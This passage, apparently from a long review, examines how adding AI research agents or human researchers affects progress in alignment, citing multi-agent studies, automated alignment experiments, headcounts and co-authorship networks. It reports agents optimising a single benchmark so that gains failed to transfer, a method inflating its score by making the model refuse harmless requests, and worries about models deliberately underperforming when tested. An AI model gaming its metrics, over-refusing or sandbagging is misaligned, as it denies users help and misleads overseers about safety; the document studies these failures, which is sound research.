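The first 50 independent agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did, so the second 50 added little. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried enlarging a single team, its score fell when it grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by between 8% and 30%, apparently because they combined sharing within each team with several independent attempts. This resembles Derex and Boyd's result, though the ten teams never exchanged members or findings.

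Agents can also hinder each other by communicating too much. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the number of exchanges grew as the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling the agents multiplied the exchanges by 3.3. All the systems had the same total budget for reasoning, and with more than three or four agents, each had too little left for its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own 12 hours, which may be why larger teams were useful in their study.

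When agents don't share their findings, however, they duplicate one another's work. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes six agents that worked separately on training a small language model. Five of them found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and the group spent about a third of its budget on duplicates. Its best result was worse than the full system's, in which agents shared their findings, but the full system also ran more experiments (71 versus 50).

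A larger group can divide the work as well as share results, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), four agents that shared their experience did better than independent agents on some tasks and worse on others. When they also had specialised roles, they produced the best result in all seven comparisons. But Wang and colleagues found that their teams did worse when one agent managed the others and assigned the work. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell whether the roles explain the different results.

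A long shared history may also slow progress. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent, four independent agents and a team of four, each setup with the same total budget. Progress levelled off in all three as agents accumulated records of past attempts and made ever smaller changes. On a programming contest problem, a team that continued from this plateau improved by 1.4%, while a team that discarded everything except its best solution improved by 9.2%, at lower cost. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs behind the 9.2% varied widely. Still, the results suggest that newcomers may be useful partly because, like the lawyer at Leiden, they haven't learned what the field has ruled out.

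In *ENPIRE* (2026), each added agent came with its own robot, and adding these pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable way to train the robots. Because the equipment grew with the number of agents, they did not have to compete for robots. A field that hired people without buying more computers could not expect the same speedup.

### Agents that work on alignment failures

Anthropic, an AI developer, has used agents of this kind on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests ("jailbreaks"). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes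 on one graphics chip, and shared the results and code so that the others could build on them.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the model's starting score and the maximum score the method closed. If training raises a model's score from 0.60 to 0.80 and the maximum is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by improving only on the easy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

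Scores rose on all ten failures. The top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tested one leading method per failure in simulated adversarial conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and most of the improvements held. The blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader than the paper's, which covers only failures that people already know how to measure.

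### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method outscored the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

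Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit a plan without seeing any results, while the agents could test a method, look at its score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in noisy tests, whereas there were about four human ideas per failure. If the quality of both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 independent ideas would still be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. The comparison therefore shows what many scored attempts can achieve, but not whether an agent has better ideas than a person.

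### More agents, more time and more starting points

Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of agents on a problem in any of their main experiments, so their results provide no curve for estimating ε. In one experiment on sycophancy, they removed the shared forum. Five agents that could see one another's results closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for five that could not. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the 6.2 percentage points between them.

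Chen and colleagues recorded progress over time in two longer runs, each with 12 agents working for a week on all ten failures at once. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many failures improved and by how much.

| Time since start | Best score, 32-billion-parameter model | Best score, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
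| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the larger model, none of the last 112 submissions improved on the earlier best. These curves show diminishing returns to more time, but they don't show the effect of adding agents. Twenty-four agents might have reached the same scores sooner or found something that 12 would have missed.

The most optimistic evidence about running agents in parallel comes from an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong model each method recovered. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents that shared their findings recovered 97%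 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. They didn't test this, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, progress on this kind of task slowed well before 100 agents.

The two Anthropic projects got conflicting results on whether agents should start with different ideas. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents with different research directions improved faster and ended higher than nine without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas about jailbreaks and found no benefit over seven runs. Those agents began with more varied methods than a team that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Chen and colleagues' result has more data behind it,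 because Wen and colleagues compared only one team in each condition. But it may show only that varied ideas don't help when agents can abandon them as soon as one approach has the best score.

### What the agents' score left out

All this effort improves only what the score measures. Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team hadn't used, the same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. All three teams raised the score they were working on, but their best methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks they hadn't seen.

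Models can also look safer by refusing to help. In the week-long run on the smaller model, one method scored 48.0, more than twice the eventual winner's score. Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests more often. Without the rule excluding such methods, the agents would have appeared to make much more progress.

Raising the score further may not keep improving safety either. For deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner in simulated conversations. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure and say they can't tell whether the benefits stop or just become too small to detect. In Wen and colleagues' work, one of the best methods improved a production model by only half a point, which was within the margin of error.

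According to Anthropic's summary of another study, teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

### Questions without a score

Most research questions don't have a numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the language model and additional money for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

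The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments without engineering help. The reviewers still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own. But the agents dismissed those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote papers about the negative results. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

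The agents could get feedback by asking other AI systems for reviews, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. One agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a weak rejection. The agents mostly responded to reviews by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. A researcher can learn from a review that a paper is bad, but often not which of the next hundred possible experiments would make it better. On a scored task, an agent can try all hundred and keep the one that scores best.

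This evidence has limits. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach. The organisers acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When they repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it made similar mistakes but found more realistic data. Better agents might do well on the same questions. Human researchers had already answered them without an automatic score, so the lack of one doesn't by itself prevent progress. Nobody varied the number of agents, so we can't tell from the rejections what ten teams would have achieved.

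### How reliable judgement lets effort add up

Judges' errors also limit the value of extra attempts. Suppose researchers make many independent attempts at a problem, and a judge picks the one that seems best. In the bell-curve model, if the judge's scores have a correlation of r with the attempts' true quality, the chosen attempt is on average r times as far above the mean as the best attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers, and about half the variation in scores turned out to be subjective. That corresponds to an r of about 0.7.

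| Correlation r | Gain from the best of 10 | Gain from the best of 100 | Perfectly judged attempts worth the same as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54σ | 2.51σ | 100 |
| 0.7 | 1.08σ | 1.76σ | about 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.46σ | 0.75σ | fewer than 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With conference reviewers of this quality, picking the best of 100 attempts works about as well as picking the best of 16 with a perfect judge. When r is 0.3, nearly all the additional work is wasted. People may not notice, because the chosen attempt still looks 2.5 standard deviations better than average when it is really only 0.75 better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that a large automated programme could end in false confidence, because alignment research includes important, hard-to-supervise tasks where neither people nor agents would spot certain systematic errors.

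Requiring more agents to agree may not solve the problem. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in existing research and keeps those that several agents support. As the number of agents rose from one to seven, the number of gaps per task fell from 6.2 to 3.9, but the rating of the best gap stayed at about 4. Agreement also can't reveal biases that all the agents share, and Trammell noted that copies of one model tend to share biases.

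If researchers have to check results by reading them, producing more results may only add to a backlog of unchecked work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that were told to make progress on a topic or a whole field. They produced a lot of what appeared to be ordinary incremental research, but the people running them hadn't reviewed enough of it to say how much was correct. The same paper cites a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

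Schools of conceptual alignment research also disagree about what a good result would be. Suppose two schools have unrelated standards and 100 attempts each. Each school can pick an attempt that is 2.5 standard deviations above average by its own standard, but the other school will on average consider it mediocre. Adding researchers then lets both schools report progress without bringing them closer to a solution they would both accept.

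Kirgis and colleagues did not test this situation, since the reviewers and the other AI systems broadly agreed about what was wrong with the papers. Researchers could test it by adapting Trammell's experiment with increasingly large groups of agents. They would give teams of different sizes the same conceptual question and ask judges from rival schools to grade the answers without knowing team size. Extra effort would be adding up despite the disagreement if all the judges gave larger teams higher grades, but not if each judge's grades rose only for answers in the style of their own school.

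## What alignment's own record shows

Alignment researchers have disagreed for years about the value of one another's results, so judges from rival schools would be easy to find. One can check whether the field lacks a paradigm by asking whether researchers agree on the main problems, accept some solutions as models even when a rival found them, use common tests, and build on other groups' results.

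### Agreement on the problems

Researchers don't fully agree on what alignment is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings. An aligned system may be one that reliably does what its developers intend, one that doesn't worsen social problems such as discrimination, or one that doesn't pursue goals of its own and take control from people. Work towards one of these aims can set back another. For example, training a language model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation. Someone who worries about a takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, which is dangerous if the model has the wrong goals. If a field doubles by adding people on both sides of such a dispute, we can't measure its progress by adding up their output.

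Surveys also divide the field in different ways. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites an analysis by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters in the alignment literature: AI agents, other AI systems such as language models, theoretical foundations, governance, and human values. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found four clusters of terms in peer-reviewed safety papers, one of which was about cybersecurity. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series of guides to research agendas, replaced the previous year's main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" and "white-box" methods, based on whether a method looks inside the model.

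The same guide counts the agendas addressing each of several well-known problems. *Orthodox Problems* lists 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and only six for the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist shutdown. But it presents these as core problems in one view of the field, so researchers from other schools may not accept the list.

### Four kinds of alignment research

Training from feedback comes closest to having a paradigm, because its researchers have a standard method and agree on its most important open problem. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an early critique, says that all the leading developers were using variants of this method. It also says that everyone working on the method acknowledged its main weakness, which is that people can't reliably judge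 the answers of a system much more capable than they are.

Alignment researchers also reuse one another's work. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, using a setup that Collin Burns and colleagues had published at OpenAI in 2023. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike co-wrote both papers, according to the reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, so the setup may have spread partly because people changed employers.

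*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), one person's overview of the field, argues that more capable models have also become better aligned by several measures, including how closely they follow their developers' written specifications, but that this improvement is too small given the higher stakes. Critics from other schools of thought mostly accept that the method works on current models but doubt it will work on much more capable ones.

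Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, agree more about tools than about goals. Two common tools are probes, which try to detect what a model's internal activity represents, and steering, which changes that activity to change the model's behaviour. Some researchers have hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. The 2025 guide's entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* describes a group that has dropped that aim and instead uses lightweight tools on specific safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals, and judges the tools by their performance on test tasks. Researchers can use another group's probe without accepting that group's theory of how models work, much as electricians could use Franklin's theory without settling how many electric fluids there were.

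Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, are the easiest results to share. The guide's page on *Evals* lists 34 papers on capabilities in general, 13 on how well models can act on their own, and 11 on whether models understand their own situation. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cited it the following year. A citation is only weak evidence of reuse. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they scored every method in their experiments on public benchmarks.

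Researchers who share a test can still disagree about what a good score shows. Jha and colleagues mention the concern that a model might deliberately do badly when it recognises that it is being tested. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities will not reassure a researcher who expects this, while another will treat the same score as progress.

Agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, shows hardly any sign of a paradigm. *The Plan*, an essay on the area, says that researchers lack the right concepts and don't know which questions matter most. People in the area often think most of the others have the wrong approach. The area is also tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists only four agent foundations groups. The largest, a ten-person team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, closed in 2024, and the analysis now lists the institute under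 advocacy. The other three groups have eight FTEs in total, compared with about 120 at interpretability groups.

### Explaining one's approach or solving a rival's problem

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth, the theorist whom Soares mentions, calls alignment preparadigmatic and compares it to the study of light before Newton. He tells newcomers to expect to put a lot of effort into explaining their concepts, tools, agenda and strategy, because in such a field they can't assume that readers share them. The published literature fits this description to some extent. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of work on giving AI systems human values, found that this work consists largely of new methods and proposals for how to think about the problem.

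Such explanations take up more time as the number of schools grows. Suppose every researcher spends 4% of their time explaining their work to each rival school. With five schools, they have 84% of their time left for research, and with ten they have 64%. If a field doubles in size by growing from five schools to ten, its total research time grows by a factor of 1.52, which gives an ε of about 0.6. If the newcomers join the existing schools instead, research time doubles.

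Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks that Wentworth's advice misreads Kuhn. He thinks a paradigm arises when one approach solves problems that people with other approaches already consider important, not when people explain their concepts until everyone agrees on an average of them. Researchers should therefore, in his view, find out which problems their rivals care about and try to solve those problems with their own methods. He names five people with different approaches, including Soares, Christiano and Leike, whom such a result would have to impress.

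Research on phages and electricity fits Kwa's reading fairly well. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar won over people who had started from other theories, and Luria and Delbrück answered a question that other biologists already had. But researchers had to understand these results to be impressed by them, so some explanation is still necessary.

Kwa also doubts that Kuhn's scheme suits alignment. He points out that it has little clear empirical support beyond case studies. He thinks physicists without a paradigm may disagree about what an explanation is, whereas people in AI safety largely agree on the goal, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and are confused about how to reach it. This seems to contradict Jha and colleagues, but they include researchers who work on discrimination and misinformation. Kwa may well be right that people whose main worry is an AI takeover largely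 agree on the goal.

Agreeing on a goal is less useful when nobody can test the ways of reaching it. Franklin's rivals could repeat his experiments on a Leyden jar. Alignment researchers can also repeat an experiment on a current model, but they can agree on the result and still disagree about whether a superintelligence would behave the same way. Some think success with current systems is good evidence about later ones, and others think it is almost no evidence. Kwa expects theories of AI agents to resemble biology more than physics, with few elegant laws and a lot of detail. If so, researchers could understand one another and make steady progress long before anyone had a complete theory.

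### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Estimating ε also requires deciding whom to count. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, argue that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They list the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered individuals, and probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent. They believe most people in AI safety do less direct work, such as evaluations, policy, and "control" (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do). They don't claim this is a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

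Several people objected in the replies to *PSA*. One estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who align existing models and study how training generalises. This commenter considers the Alignment Research Center's work some of the most promising on methods that could work at any level of capability, but thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help. Another commenter explained the stricter definition by saying that the easiest ways to align a current model may depend on the model being weak, so researchers who aim at current models will tend to choose methods that later fail.

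These definitions give very different growth figures for the same period. Suppose the number of people working directly on superintelligence stayed at 20 while the rest of the field grew from 280 to 580. By the broad definition, the number of researchers doubled, and one could ask whether progress more than doubled. By the narrow definition, the field didn't grow, so a lack of progress wouldn't be evidence about what more people could achieve.

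Optimists argue that the field has barely begun. When they made this case, it had about 150 full-time technical researchers, up from perhaps five a decade earlier. Most hard scientific problems have taken far more people and time, so slow progress is expected from so few researchers. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the problem is hopeless, but it doesn't support increasing returns, because a very small field can make slow progress whatever its ε is.

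Optimists also expect more people to produce more research agendas, making it likely that at least one is right. Sceptics replied at the time that the number of research groups had grown rapidly, yet almost every agenda on a recent list was at least five years old. They also reported that leading researchers complained of newcomers with little background taking up their time and making it harder to think. One optimist suggested a simpler explanation for the lack of new agendas, which was that the first researchers had to invent their own because there were none to join, while later arrivals could choose an existing one. If that is right, new agendas would become rarer even in a healthy field, and the people who joined existing ones might well be producing results that others can use.

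### The number of researchers

McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, plus another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. His technical list for 2025 contains 70 organisations. For each one, he looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and its research output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess of its headcount. An exponential curve fitted to his data from 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year and doubles every 3.6 years. Going from 300 to 600 in three years would require growth of 26% a year.

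The two figures come from different methods. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind's 30 safety FTEs therefore appear in his data from 2010, when it was founded. He agrees that the resulting total of about 50 FTEs for 2015 is too high. Because the 2025 method moves later hiring back to each organisation's first year, it probably understates recent growth at older organisations.

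The 2025 total is probably too low as well. It includes 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and several readers found these figures surprisingly small. McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full-time and accepts that he may have underestimated these companies. University researchers are also easy to miss, because many don't call their work AI safety. The table lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of its members estimated about 18.

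One reader noticed that McAleese's later estimates for past years were consistently higher than his earlier ones. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, the true number in 2025 could be 50% to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the longer list of organisations and the new assumption about their size could also explain the revisions. The reply to *PSA* that mentions a few hundred people is more recent, but it covers only direct alignment work, so it doesn't update McAleese's total.

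### Too few supervisors

Many more people want to work in the field than it can absorb. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. Even with enough money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with a candidate. Some large organisations had room for more staff but could not get internal approval to hire.

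Such a shortage could lower ε temporarily. Suppose a field has 50 senior and 200 junior researchers, and each senior can supervise four juniors. A senior produces two results a year, a supervised junior produces one, and an unsupervised junior produces 0.2. The field produces 300 results a year. It then doubles by hiring 250 juniors, whom nobody has time to supervise. Output rises only to 350, so ε is 0.22. Some years later, 50 of the juniors have become seniors. The field now has 100 seniors and 400 juniors, all of them supervised, and produces 600 results a year. Compared with the original field, ε is 1.

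Adding supervisors therefore restores the output lost to the shortage but doesn't create increasing returns. Someone who measured only the recovery would see output rise by 71% with the same number of researchers, and could easily mistake this for the benefit of a larger field.

Employers' caution probably hides part of the shortage's effect. If employers reject everyone who would need close supervision, those people never appear in McAleese's count, and output per FTE stays high. The shortage then limits how fast the field can grow, but it would reduce measured returns only if funders supported the rejected applicants anyway.

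The interviews are less useful for judging training programmes. According to MATS Research, employers value fellowships because they can watch candidates work for longer than in a job interview, but three months is often too short to tell whether someone is independent or only does well under close supervision. This shows that fellowships help employers choose people, but not that they make people better researchers. Counting the fellows who find jobs wouldn't settle this, because selective programmes admit people who might have found jobs anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected. MATS also has an interest in the answer, and it describes the study as a synthesis of impressions.

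Supervision may become easier as juniors gain experience, but AI tools could work against this. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers get far more out of these tools than juniors do, because seniors notice when AI-generated code is badly designed. Juniors often accept it and build software that someone else has to rewrite. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A senior researcher who needs fewer assistants can produce more now, but if organisations stop hiring juniors, fewer people will gain the experience to supervise others later.

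The interviewees currently mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda. Most of the technical organisations expect people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems do more of the routine work. This shift could bring new ideas into the field, but it would also give everyone more schools of thought to understand.

### Co-authorship in AI safety

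Publication records could show whether these researchers at least work in one connected community. In *AI safety*, an early bibliometric study, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that research had increased significantly from 2015 onwards and concluded that most technical issues were still open. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They searched twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers on AI safety or AI ethics, first by keyword and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

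The network includes only the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers. The table shows how often a chain of co-authors of a given length or shorter connects two people chosen at random.

| Steps between co-authors | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The last figure for safety researchers implies a giant component, a single cluster containing a large share of the authors. The chance that two random authors both belong to a cluster is the square of its share of all authors. For 40% of pairs to be connected, one cluster would have to contain about 63% of the safety authors if everyone else worked in very small groups. Even if the others formed sizeable clusters, the largest would contain at least 40%. It could be larger still if some authors are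 connected only through chains of more than seven steps.

By comparison, *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) found that the largest cluster among people who published AI papers from 1998 to 2017 contained 1,914 of 17,316, or 11%. This doesn't mean safety researchers are more united than AI researchers were, because the older study included everyone, while Roytburg and Miller left out the 78% of authors with a single paper, who are often poorly connected. AI research also advanced a great deal in those two decades despite its fragmented network.

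Roytburg and Miller emphasise the divide between safety and ethics, and calculate that 83% of collaborations in the network stay within one of the two communities. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each community are connected, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. This gap is modest, and at seven steps it is no longer statistically significant. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the network as a whole rather than the divide.

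The study also covers a different population from McAleese's. It classifies 9,634 people as purely safety authors, 16 times his number of FTEs, because its keywords include broad topics such as robustness and explainability and it counts everyone who contributed to even one paper. It leaves out preprints, company reports and online forums, where much of the theoretical work appears. The giant component therefore shows that people who publish on safety at large conferences often work together, but not whether an interpretability researcher would accept a result in agent foundations. Citron and Way's physics data suggest that it is also weak evidence about ε.

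### Why nobody can calculate ε from this record

Estimating ε requires knowing how much the field's output grew between 2022 and 2025, and how much of that growth came from having more researchers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that useful output tripled. The table shows the implied ε, depending on how fast the number of researchers grew and how much more productive each person became for other reasons.

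| Growth in researchers | No other gains | Others made each person 1.5 times as productive | Others made each person twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.71 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

McAleese's totals correspond to the middle row, but his fitted curve gives growth of only 1.77 times over three years, and growth could have been more than twofold if the companies he undercounted hired heavily. An undercount distorts the growth estimate only if it misses a different share of researchers in each year. That may have happened here, because he changed his list and his assumptions between the two counts.

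Choosing between the columns is even harder. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that AI tools had "completely changed" their work within three years, roughly the period in which the number of researchers doubled. New institutions also brought money and staff. The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has 50 FTEs in McAleese's table. Researchers also gained more capable models to study, but those outside the leading companies can't study how a safety method works in a production system.

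Published output grew partly because AI research as a whole was growing. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of academic AI preprints rose by 44% from 2023 to 2024 and by another 33% the year after, both faster than the 21% growth McAleese gives for safety researchers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists safety among the topics that were becoming more prominent. Many of the new safety papers may come from machine-learning researchers who took up a popular topic and aren't counted as part of the field.

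Even with a better count of people and papers, the tripling would still be a guess, because it depends on what counts as progress. Current models have clearly improved at following their specifications over these years, but someone who counts only methods that would work on a superintelligence may see almost no progress, and would get a very different ε from the same researchers and papers.
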